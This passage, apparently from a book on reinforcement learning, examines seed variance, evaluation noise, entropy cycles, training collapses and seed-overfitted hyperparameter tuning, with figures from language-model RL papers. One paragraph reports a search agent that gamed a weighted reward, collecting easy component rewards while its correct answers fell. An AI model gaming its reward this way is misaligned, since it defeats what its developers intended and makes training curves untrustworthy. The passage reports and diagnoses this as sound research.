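In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the highest on two small tests, AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The 15-point figure is too high for an ordinary standard deviation, because a model's score on 30 questions has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points, if its answers are independent of each other. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst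 seeds. In the paper's main results, most standard deviations are between 2 and 8 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

A standard deviation of 5 points can still produce a false discovery. If a team tests two equally good models once each, the new one will score at least 7 points higher than the old one about 16% of the time.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under identical conditions, with ten evaluation seeds on the AIME tests and three on MATH500. The table shows seven models that different teams trained with RL from the same starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1. Each entry is the change in points from the starting model.

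| RL-trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |

Variation across evaluation seeds gives each AIME gain a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these disappeared. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME tests, at more than three standard errors on each. FastCuRL is borderline. Hochlehnert and colleagues judge that its gain did not carry over significantly to the newer test and suspect overfitting to the older one, but its 4.7-point gain on the newer test is a little over twice the standard error from the seeds.

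Gains from RL held up better when training started from base models, which had no such imitation training. On MATH500, these gains were too large for evaluation noise to explain. A method called Oat-Zero raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.7% to 73.5%, and three methods raised the score of the 7-billion version from 64.3% to between 76% and 80%.

Each row of the table is based on one released model. A gain that holds across ten evaluation seeds shows that that model's weights are better than the starting model's, but not that a second training run with the same recipe would reproduce the gain.

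More evaluation seeds also do not correct for changes in the test set-up. In the same study, the score of one Open-RS model on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Even with only one dataset, the standard error of this 7.7-point difference would be about 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Verma suspects a change in the answer extraction, the tool description, the search index or some other part of the set-up, but has not resolved the discrepancy. In another case, a trained model scored 16.7 points above its starting point when it always chose the most probable word, but 23.6 points below it when the test allowed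 long written reasoning.

Reports of lost diversity have the same weakness. Earlier work found that training can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss. DeepScaleR gained 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 0.2 with ten, but on AMC 2023 it gained 6.1 with one attempt and lost 1.7 with ten. Verma reports a loss, with first-attempt accuracy up by about 2 points and success within 64 attempts down by about 3. But by the seed-count rule in the same book, establishing a 2-point change would take about 99 runs per condition.

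### How far apart two training runs land

Direct measurements of the spread between training runs are rarer, and they disagree. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to fix software and work in a computer terminal. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) covers models trained on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and gives three-run averages for two of the models. Verma's figure comes from a long series of runs on one or a few graphics processors.

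| Measurement | What differed between the runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues, main tests | Chance, the exported checkpoint and, in one run, the learning rate | Standard deviation 0.8 points (range 1.6) |
| Raoof and colleagues, tests unlike the training tasks | The same | Standard deviation 1.0 points (range 2.0) |
| Li and colleagues, AlfWorld | Training seed | ±2.4 and ±2.6 points |
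| Li and colleagues, WebShop | Training seed | ±4.1 and ±1.8 points |
| Verma | Training seed | Standard deviation about 5 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from the way each team scored its runs. Raoof and colleagues average over several tests, which cancels much of the noise in each. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%, a much wider spread than in the averages. When they evaluated one checkpoint twice, the two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most tests and by about 11 points on a finance test with only 50 tasks. They conclude that most of the variation on individual tests is evaluation noise.

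As in the grid-world audit described earlier, the measured spread between runs includes this noise. Li and colleagues report WebShop success rates for single runs that are all close to multiples of 1/256, so each rate probably comes from 256 attempts. At a success rate of 67%, chance in those attempts alone could produce a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which would account for much of the ±4.1. Verma's 5 points could be entirely evaluation noise if the test had 100 questions. With 500 questions, evaluation noise could contribute at most 2.2 points, which would leave about 4.5 points due to training.

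The spread across seeds also depends on the training set-up. Verma found that it was about three times smaller with 4-bit weights than with 16-bit weights. Language-model RL therefore has no single seed variance, and a team that borrows a figure from another project may misjudge the number of runs it needs by a factor of nine or more, because that number grows with the square of the spread.

Spreads of a few points look small compared with those in games and robotics. One likely reason is that all runs in a comparison start from the same pretrained weights. Varying the initial weights produced the widest spread in Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout experiment, and language-model RL mostly lacks this source of randomness. The runs are also short, with only 48 updates in Raoof's main run.

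The choice of checkpoint can also hide instability. That same run later collapsed, but the team had already exported its model. The 2-point range therefore measures how repeatable training is up to the exported checkpoint, not how often runs collapse.

Even a rough estimate of the spread between repeats helps in interpreting other results. Raoof and colleagues trained one model on each of eight sources of practice tasks, with average scores from 14.1% to 21.7%. They compare this 7.6-point gap with the 2-point range between repeats and conclude that the data source matters. This conclusion holds for the best source, whose two near-repeats scored 21.2% and 19.7%, both above the runner-up's 17.4%. The scores for the other seven sources span only 3.3 points. Seven runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 1 point would typically span 2.7 points, so the ranking among those seven sources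 could be mostly luck.

### Entropy that falls, erupts and falls again

The best-documented cycle in language-model training is in the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. When a model answers single questions, entropy tends to fall early and stay low. Verma describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them, the model then tries fewer alternatives, and training reinforces an even narrower set.

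Li and colleagues found a different pattern in *agents*, models that act over several turns by calling tools or giving commands. They divide it into three phases:

1. **Descent.** The model learns the required format for its actions. The share of valid actions rises quickly, probability moves to a small set of valid answers, and entropy falls.
2. **Eruption.** Entropy rises sharply while the reward stalls or drops. The model repeats sentences and, in the online shop, selects product attributes that do not exist on the page.
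3. **Subsidence.** The model's answers are now more varied. Training reinforces the correct ones again and entropy sinks, which prepares the next eruption.

The pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. The models were trained with GRPO and GIGPO, a related method for agents, on AlfWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search tool. A bug in one environment is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. However, several of the additional runs in the paper's appendix show only a single rise late in training, which does not amount to a cycle.

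The proposed mechanism is interference between answers. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i, and Aⱼ the advantage of answer j. After a small update, the log-probability of answer i changes in proportion to

Σⱼ Aⱼ · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the answers in the group. If two answers have similar internal representations in the model, their gradients tend to point the same way, and pushing one down pushes the other down too.

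A group of two answers shows the effect. The correct answer has advantage +1 and a gradient of length 1, the incorrect one has advantage −1 and a gradient of length 2, and c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in proportion to 1 − 2c. At c = 0.3 the change is +0.4. At c = 0.9 it is −0.8, so the correct answer becomes less likely even though the algorithm rewarded it. The incorrect answer also becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that the model rarely wrote before. If the two answers were among the most probable, entropy rises. Li and colleagues argue that the greater variety of answers then makes the gradients less similar, which ends the eruption, and that the gradients become similar again because the model goes back to concentrating on correct answers.

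They support this with three observations. Correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily in plots of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal representations on all three tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, answers with negative advantages interfered most with the rest of their group just before an eruption, and this pattern had largely disappeared just after it. The average log-probability of valid answers also fell during training.

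The average log-probability of answers sampled from a policy is, by definition, minus the entropy of its answers. Once nearly all answers are valid, a fall in that average is practically the same fact as the rise in entropy, so this last observation is not evidence for what caused the rise.

### Could noise sustain the eruptions?

The paper proves conditions under which each step of the mechanism occurs, but not that the steps form a closed cycle. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that interference alone could keep the cycle going without noise.

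The probabilities of all possible answers to a question must sum to 1, so the average of the gradients gᵢ, weighted by how often the model writes each answer, is exactly zero. The average over a group of eight answers is not zero, because the sample is small. The paper measures an answer's interference by multiplying its gradient by this group average, so with an infinitely large group the measure would be zero for every answer. The measure describes how an update affects the particular answers in the batch, but does not show that the mean update makes correct answers less likely overall. For a single question with pass-or-fail rewards, a small exact step can only raise the total probability of correct answers.

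The argument from the section on games also applies here. A shop simulator does not learn, so the agent has no opponent, and small exact steps on one fixed objective cannot cycle. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this. With pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, it only changes the objective for each question from the success rate p to 2·arcsin(√p), which is also fixed. A true limit cycle would need something else, such as steps that are too large, an optimiser with momentum, repeated use of old batches, or a mismatch between the training and inference engines. Real runs may have several of these, so a structural cycle remains possible. A noise-sustained cycle is also possible, and Li and colleagues do not rule it out, because none of their experiments varies the noise.

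The repeated runs do not settle the matter either, because the three-run averages cover final scores, not the timing or height of the eruptions. The policy also does not seem to return to its starting point after each swing, since repeated sentences and format errors that appeared during an eruption often persisted after it and sometimes grew. The entropy may therefore go up and down while the policy as a whole drifts towards worse behaviour. Comparing saved policies, as described in the section on measurements, would show how much of the movement repeats.

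Several tests could separate the explanations:

- **More questions per batch, at the same average step length.** By the square-root rule from Galla's model, four times as many questions should halve the swings if noise sustains them.
- **More answers per question.** This weakens the chance alignment inside each group. If eruptions shrink much more than they do with extra questions, the small group is probably to blame.
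- **A frozen checkpoint from just before an eruption.** The team keeps the weights fixed, collects answers for many batches and averages the resulting updates. If a few small steps along this average raise entropy as quickly as the original run did, the mean update drives the eruption.

The eruptions are sudden and the recoveries slow, much like the noise-triggered excursions in the chemical reaction described earlier. If noise also triggers the eruptions, a larger batch would make them rarer but not smaller, so the batch tests need to measure the intervals between eruptions as well as their height.

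In one intervention, Li and colleagues added a training term that pushes the representations of correct and incorrect answers apart, and the eruptions shrank. This supports the idea that similarity between the representations contributes to the eruptions, but a damping term would shrink swings whether they were structural or caused by noise.

### Collapses

Some runs do not recover. When Li and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on WebShop with GRPO, the reward fell to zero after an eruption, and the final success rate was 0%. The same model trained with GIGPO reached 75%. Each result comes from a single run, so GIGPO may have avoided the collapse by chance.

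Raoof and colleagues describe the collapse in their main run more fully. They trained the model on short programming problems, with a reward of 1 if its program passed all the tests. The average reward peaked near 0.51 around update 35 and later fell to about 0.13. During the fall, the model wrote much longer reasoning and made fewer tool calls, until about 80% of its attempts ran out of time. The team released the model from update 45, which they place before the collapse.

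The researchers attribute the collapse to the practice problems. The reward stayed around 0.5 and was hard to improve, so training pushed the model to work longer on each problem, eventually too long. They compare this with a run on tasks written for freelancers, where the reward climbed from 0.54 to 0.73 without a collapse and the model learned to work more briefly. The gradual change in behaviour fits their explanation better than it fits a single unlucky batch.

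Even so, each data source had only one run, and the training settings are other possible causes of the collapse. The system could train on answers up to 16 updates old, a third of the whole run, and it had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. These settings would affect both runs, but the practice problems may have determined which run was vulnerable. The near-repeats do not test this, because they show only that the phase before the collapse is reproducible.

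*LongCat-Next* found a few strongly mismatched tokens at the start of collapses. This is good evidence about what triggered the collapses but weaker evidence about what caused them, since a policy already close to failure might have collapsed at the next disturbance anyway. The VeXact experiments give stronger evidence about the cause because they removed the mismatch altogether.

A collapse can also occur without changing the reward curve. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of several rewards: one for correct answers, and others for using evidence, keeping costs low and avoiding repeated searches. The training reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to collect the easier rewards, and giving those only for correct answers solved the problem. The diagnosis of a structural fault is fairly convincing despite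 the small number of runs, because the formula rewards the observed behaviour and more data would only teach the agent to exploit it more precisely.

A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because the run may have settled or may have run out of informative questions. In GRPO, a group whose answers all succeed or all fail has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight answers will be unanimous. Verma reports a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model had a loss of exactly zero on 70% of steps but was still learning on the rest. Logging the share of unanimous groups shows which of the two has happened.

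### What one expensive run can show

Most of these reports rest on single runs because repeating them takes too much computation. The main run of Raoof and colleagues took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, for a model that is small by current standards. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes about four runs per method, or about 9,000 GPU-hours to compare two methods. If it is 5 points, the same comparison takes nearly 200 runs in total and more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A team with only one run cannot estimate its standard deviation, so it does not know how many runs it needs.

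One run can still establish facts about the model it produced. Raoof and colleagues tested their model before and after RL on the same 100 software tasks. After RL, it solved 18 tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. If RL had made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. This shows that this model improved, but not that the recipe works reliably.

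Verma similarly argues that a single seed can support a claim about a quantity with many independent measurements inside one run, such as the speed of text generation over many prompts, but not a claim that a method gains 2 points or is stable, because those claims are about what other runs would do. Verma also describes a result that could not be reproduced because it depended on a software library that had changed between the two attempts. Running another seed would not have revealed this.

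One long run can partly replace repeated runs as evidence of a cycle. Ten eruptions at regular intervals in one run are better evidence of a repeating process than one eruption in each of ten runs, but they do not show whether noise sustains the process.

Restarting from a saved checkpoint takes the least computing time when testing whether a collapse repeats. In the run of Raoof and colleagues, everything after the peak took about 13 of the 48 updates. Four restarts from the peak with new seeds would take about as much computing time as one more full run, if all updates take equally long. If each restart had only a one-in-two chance of collapsing, all four would collapse one time in 16. Four collapses would therefore be fair evidence that the run was already heading for failure at its peak.

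## When tuning cures a fault and when it hides one

A team whose runs keep collapsing can often get a good curve by lowering the learning rate, strengthening a penalty or releasing an earlier checkpoint. Such a change cures a structural fault if the noise-free dynamics now settle as long as the new setting is kept. It hides the fault if the dynamics would still cycle or collapse and the change only affects when training stops or which results the team reports.

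### How annealing freezes a cycle

Annealing means lowering the learning rate to zero, or close to it, by the end of training. Near a stable point this is good practice, because the small late steps average out the noise. A run on a cycle also stops, but at an arbitrary point on the cycle, because the remaining steps add up to a finite distance.

In the earlier xy game, suppose the players circle at a learning rate of 0.01 and then lower it linearly to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The learning rates over those steps sum to 5, which takes the players through 286 degrees, about four fifths of a turn. They move only 3 degrees in the last 100 steps, so the end of the plot is flat.

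Different seeds are at different phases of the cycle when the learning rate decays, so they stop at different phases. Each run looks settled but the final scores differ, as they would with multiple attractors. To separate the two explanations, the team restarts from the checkpoint just before the decay and keeps the learning rate constant for another 314 steps, or half a cycle, before decaying it. A cycling run then stops on the opposite side of the loop, while a run that had settled ends up where it did before.

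### Choosing checkpoints and dropping seeds

Reporting only the best checkpoint hides a cycle and gives a higher score to a run whose performance swings more. Evaluation noise also inflates the best score, even when the policy has settled. If repeated tests of a settled policy have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 3.7 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint removes the inflation from noise but not the gain from the cycle, because the policy at the peak really is that good. A team that needs one good model for a fixed task can use that checkpoint, but its score is not evidence that the algorithm converges. In self-play, the model may also perform worse than its score suggests, because it earned that score against the opponent it had at that point in training.

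Dropping failed seeds removes the evidence altogether. In Tanaka and Mahmood's sweep, about 30% of PPO runs failed to swing a pendulum upright. A team that dismissed such failures as technical faults and kept starting runs until five succeeded would discard about two on average, and the five remaining curves would agree closely. Papers rarely report discarded runs, and Verma complains that those on language-model training come "with the failures edited out". It is therefore hard to say how common this practice is.

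### Tuning on the seeds in the results table

When a team tunes hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, it selects for lucky seeds as well as good settings. Suppose one setting scores 85 on every seed, while ten others score 100 on 30% of seeds and 20 on the rest, for a true average of 44. If the team tries each setting on one seed, at least one unstable setting will beat the stable one 97% of the time. The chance falls to 24% with three seeds per setting and 2% with five. If an unstable setting wins and the team reports its results on the tuning seeds, the table will show a score of 100 with no spread.

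Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found settings of this kind in real sweeps, where some of the best single runs came from unstable settings with a low median. Performance also depended heavily on the setting. When they varied one hyperparameter at a time for PPO, DQN and SAC, with five seeds per value, the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

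They then measured how well tuned settings carry over to new seeds. They trained PPO on Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The agent loses one point per step and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a loss of 500 points is total failure. They searched for settings with random search and with DEHB, which tests many settings on short runs and continues the promising ones. The table gives the average number of points lost with the settings each method selected.

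| Search method | Seeds per setting | Cost on the tuning seeds | Cost on ten new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| DEHB | 10 | 156 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |

Lucky seeds can explain the first row but are very unlikely to explain the third. If every run either succeeds at a cost of 79 or fails at 500, an average of 465 means that about 8% of runs succeed. Five successes in a row would then occur about four times in a million, and each search had few chances to find such a streak because its budget was only ten full runs. Something else probably differed between DEHB's tuning runs and the test runs. Random search had a much smaller gap, so the search method may be part of the explanation.

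Over-tuning to seeds also happens outside reinforcement learning. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) demonstrated it on a program that solves logic puzzles. Tuning and testing used the same puzzle and differed only in their seeds. A search that used one seed per trial found settings that performed best on that seed, but the advantage did not carry over to 1,000 other seeds.

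Tuning with few seeds also makes comparisons between algorithms less repeatable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned each algorithm on two of six tasks and then scored it with 250 seeds. Even with that many scoring seeds, the conclusions varied more between experiments that chose their settings from three seeds than between those that used 100.

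Methods can also differ in how much they are tuned. The original tuning of one published method that Eimer and colleagues used as a baseline took 810 runs, while their own larger searches took 64. A method with a small range of stable settings benefits most from a long search, and its final score does not show how small that range was.

### How wide the working range is

Töpperwien and colleagues measured the range directly by training four methods that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience. They used 64 combinations of the learning rate and a setting that controls how strongly the policy favours high-advantage actions. For each method, they counted the combinations that reached at least 90% of its own best success rate. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a block.

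| Method | AntMaze: best success rate | AntMaze: share of settings near the best | Cube: best success rate | Cube: share of settings near the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 83% | 66% | 28% | 8% |
| QRL | 84% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| GCIVL | 74% | 3% | 91% | 56% |
| GCIQL | 70% | 3% | 77% | 28% |

On AntMaze, the best success rates are within 14 points of each other, but the working ranges differ by a factor of about 20. For GCIVL and GCIQL, the working range is 3%, or two of 64 combinations. A team that tried ten combinations at random would miss both 73% of the time and might conclude that the method doesn't work.

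The share of settings that come close to a method's best result means little without the success rate. In a third task, a quarter of CRL's settings came within 80% of its best, but its best success rate was only 19%. The range of settings that work also depends on the whole training procedure. When Töpperwien and colleagues changed how QRL turns its values into a policy, which also required an extra learned model, QRL's share on AntMaze fell from 59% to 2%.

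### Training past the usual length

A fault can also stay hidden because training stops before it appears. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* trained PPO for 50 million steps to make a simulated ant walk in an unchanging task. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps, so a run stopped there would have looked healthy. Performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

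By then, most of the network's units were dormant: they had practically stopped responding to the input. A penalty on large weights reduced the damage but kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used units, worked better with a slight weight penalty. Without the penalty, its results depended heavily on its own settings.

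*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which credits Dohare and colleagues with discovering the decline, found it in several simulated robot tasks but not in others. In the affected tasks, updates changed the policy by larger amounts as training went on. Limiting the size of the weights kept these changes small, and performance continued to improve. Together, these results are better evidence of a cure than the score alone, because the diagnosis pointed to the size of the policy changes.

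PPO limits the probability ratio to keep policy updates small. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that this limit stops working once the network's representation deteriorates, and that performance then collapses beyond recovery. A stabiliser that passes every test early in a run can therefore still fail later.

Late trouble in PPO sometimes comes from noise. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trace some plateaus to the finite sample of experience, which becomes a poor guide to the true objective as training proceeds. Smaller policy changes or more data per round address that cause directly, so tuning cures the fault. There is also no proof that PPO must fail in the long run. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show that,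 under standard theoretical assumptions, PPO's repeated updates on the same batch amount to approximate gradient ascent, and that the method converges if the resulting bias is controlled. The theorem makes data reuse in itself a less likely cause of failure, but a real network may not satisfy those assumptions for 50 million steps.

### When a stabiliser really changes the dynamics

In the iterated preference training described earlier, a strong enough pull towards a fixed reference makes the policy converge even when preferences are cyclic. This is a cure by the definition above, because the noise-free loop settles and stays settled while training continues. But as with the frozen anchors in matching pennies, where it settles depends partly on the reference.

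With a fixed reference and β = 3, training on the three answers that each beat the next 80% of the time is certain to converge from every starting policy, but the reference affects where it ends. If the reference gives A 60% of the probability and B and C 20% each, the policy ends at 55% A, 16% B and 29% C. If the reference favours B in the same way, the policy ends at 55% B. People would prefer a policy that always answers C to the first policy 62% of the time, whereas no policy beats an even mixture of the three answers more than half the time. Every seed gives the same result, so a sweep over seeds would not reveal the cycle that the reference suppressed or the bias it introduced.

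A bonus for randomness works in a similar way in games. In matching pennies, it pulls the players towards 50% heads, which happens to be the equilibrium, so it stops the rotation without shifting play away from the equilibrium. In a game whose equilibrium is 90% heads, the same bonus would shift the point where play settles. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, which rises if the policy settles in the wrong place. Their good results for PPO with a strong bonus are therefore evidence that the policy settled close to an equilibrium, not just that it stopped changing.

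### Is the learning rate or the software at fault?

Researchers disagree about the cause of collapses that accompany training-inference mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat them as an optimisation problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems, and its accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch between the training and inference engines rose. Switching the number format from BF16 to the more precise FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Several corrections that reweight or discard tokens only postponed it, but one that caps each token's weight prevented it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also kept the mismatch low.

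They base the learning-rate schedule on a warning sign, a sudden increase in answer length. The average length tripled within a few steps, around step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter model. They multiply that step number by about 1.8 to get a decay period, then halve the learning rate after each period until it reaches 10% of its starting value.

The results for the 4-billion-parameter model allow a rough test of whether the schedule only slows the run down. If the collapse depended only on the sum of the learning rates so far, each run would collapse when its sum reached the original run's sum at step 300.

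| Decay period | Step at which the run has covered that distance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 300 | Collapse |
| 250 steps | 350 | Later collapse |
| 204 steps | 396 | Stable |
| 125 steps | about 1,160 | Stable |

The run with a period of 204 is the most informative because, if it stayed stable well beyond step 396, slower travel alone cannot explain its success. But the runs with periods of 204 and 250 had opposite outcomes despite nearly identical schedules. Each setting seems to have been run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

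The paper's own theory suggests a limit to what the learning rate can repair. Let b be the bias that the mismatch adds to the gradient of the objective F, and V the variance of the sampling noise. With the symbols of the earlier ascent formula, the expected gain per step is at least

α(1 − αL/2) · |∇F|² + α(1 − αL) · (∇F · b) − (α²L/2) · (V + |b|²)

When the learning rate α is small, halving it roughly halves the first two terms and quarters the last. Lowering the rate therefore reduces the harm from noise faster than it reduces progress. The middle term shrinks in proportion to progress, so a bias that points against the gradient cancels the same share of the gain at any small rate. If that bias is larger than the gradient, the formula does not guarantee improvement at any learning rate.

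Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They treat a growing gradient as a warning sign that noise dominates, but a growing bias would also enlarge the gradient. The frozen-checkpoint test suggested earlier for the entropy eruptions would distinguish the two causes.

The main evidence for blaming the software comes from the VeXact experiments, in which removing the mismatch also removed the collapse. This is strong evidence that the mismatch was necessary for those collapses. It is consistent with the learning-rate result, because a failure that needs both a mismatch and large steps will disappear when either is removed.

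*LongCat-Next* describes a feedback loop that could connect the two accounts. In its training on image questions, entropy and mismatch rose together. The mismatch let garbled tokens into the training data, training made such tokens more likely, and the next batch contained more of them. Smaller steps would weaken this loop, and identical engines would break it. The team instead broke it by discarding whole answers that had unusually high entropy or contained even one token on which the engines strongly disagreed. A filter like this can also make entropy look lower than it is, so the entropy curve should include the discarded answers.

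The evidence that the software causes these collapses is stronger, because VeXact changed the software and left the learning rate alone. It is still unclear whether the schedule cures the collapses or only delays them. Its learning rate never falls to zero, which favours a cure, but at 10% of the original rate a run needs 3,000 steps to move as far as it did in the first 300. A decisive experiment would test both engines with both schedules and run for several times 3,000 steps.

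### What SEAL's rescue of one run shows

Li and colleagues propose that interference between correct and incorrect answers causes entropy eruptions, and they designed SEAL to reduce it. SEAL attaches a small classifier to the model's representation of each token. The classifier learns to predict whether the token comes from a correct answer, and its error is added to the training loss, which pushes the representations of correct and incorrect answers apart.

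The most striking result comes from the smallest Llama model in the online shop, where GRPO training collapsed to a success rate of 0% without SEAL and reached 79.69% with it. Most of that gain comes from avoiding the collapse. With GIGPO, where training did not collapse, SEAL raised the success rate only from 75.00% to 78.90%. The GRPO comparison also rests on a single pair of runs. If SEAL had no effect and half of all such runs collapsed, a quarter of such pairs would still show a collapse without SEAL and a success with it.

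Averages over three runs are available for two larger models trained with GRPO.

| Model and task | Without SEAL | With SEAL | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion, online shop | 67.1% | 77.0% | 3.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion, household tasks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, online shop | 77.0% | 77.7% | 0.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, household tasks | 82.2% | 83.4% | 0.6 |

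All four gains are positive, but only the first can be distinguished from chance. The shop gains were larger in the main results, which come from single runs, at 14.5 points for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen.

SEAL shrank the eruptions and made the models repeat fewer sentences. It also worked over a broad range of weights for the extra term, so the benefit does not depend on a single setting. These results are good signs that SEAL makes training steadier, but weaker evidence that it does so for the proposed reason.

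A classifier can separate two groups of answers perfectly while their representations remain almost parallel. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) differ in the sign of the second entry, but the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98. In the paper's formula, interference depends on that angle, not on whether a classifier can tell the answers apart. The extra classifier term could also help simply by slowing the reinforcement learning, because an optimiser such as Adam limits the size of the whole step and the classifier term takes up part of it.

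Two controls would test the diagnosis. The first is to measure the interference between answers with and without SEAL, at checkpoints with similar entropy. The second is to train the classifier on shuffled labels, which keeps the extra term but removes its connection to correctness. If shuffled labels stabilised the entropy just as well, SEAL would still be useful for that purpose, but its success would not be evidence about interference between correct and incorrect answers.

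### Checks that separate a cure from concealment

Relaxing a setting is most useful as a test when the setting followed a schedule. Once an annealed run has settled, the team can raise the learning rate again and see whether the earlier cycle returns. A moderate increase is best, since a large one may cause overshooting unrelated to the original problem. If the cycle returns after the team removes a permanent stabiliser, such as a fixed reference, that proves little, because removing a genuine cure would have the same effect. A better test is to keep training with the stabiliser in place.

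The length of that extra training should depend on when the original run failed. If a run collapsed at step 300 and the team then cut the learning rate to a tenth, 1,000 calm steps are not evidence of a cure, because they amount to only about 100 steps at the old rate. In the PPO runs on the simulated ant, the learning rate was not the suspected cause of the decline, so steps can be compared directly, and a remedy has to hold beyond the 20 million steps at which the untreated agent failed completely.

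Training at a different scale tests whether the team understands why its setting works. The rule that the decay period should be 1.8 times the step at which answer length surges comes from two models of the same family. If answer length causes the problem, the rule should also predict the right decay period for a model whose answers lengthen much later. If every new model needs its own search for a stable period, the rule probably reflects something specific to the first two models.

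A report should give the best score along with the width of the working range, the range searched, the number of runs used for each method and the results on fresh seeds. Eimer and colleagues found that average performance usually changes gradually from one setting to the next, so a setting that works while both its neighbours fail should be rerun. A narrow working range does not prove that tuning has hidden a fault, though. In the xy game with a weak penalty, the players truly converge, but only at learning rates below 0.198.

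A remedy also gives better evidence about the cause if the team writes down beforehand what else it should change.

| Remedy and suspected fault | What should happen if the diagnosis is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, against a preference cycle | The policy stops returning to earlier favourites, and its end point shifts with the reference | The favourites keep rotating, only more slowly |
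| Learning-rate decay, against mismatch | Disagreement between the engines stays low for thousands of steps at the lowest rate | Disagreement keeps growing at a slower pace |
| Weight clipping, against the late decline of PPO | Policy changes per update stay small beyond the old point of collapse | Policy changes stay small but the score falls anyway |
| SEAL, against interference between answers | Interference falls before the entropy swings shrink | Shuffled labels work equally well |
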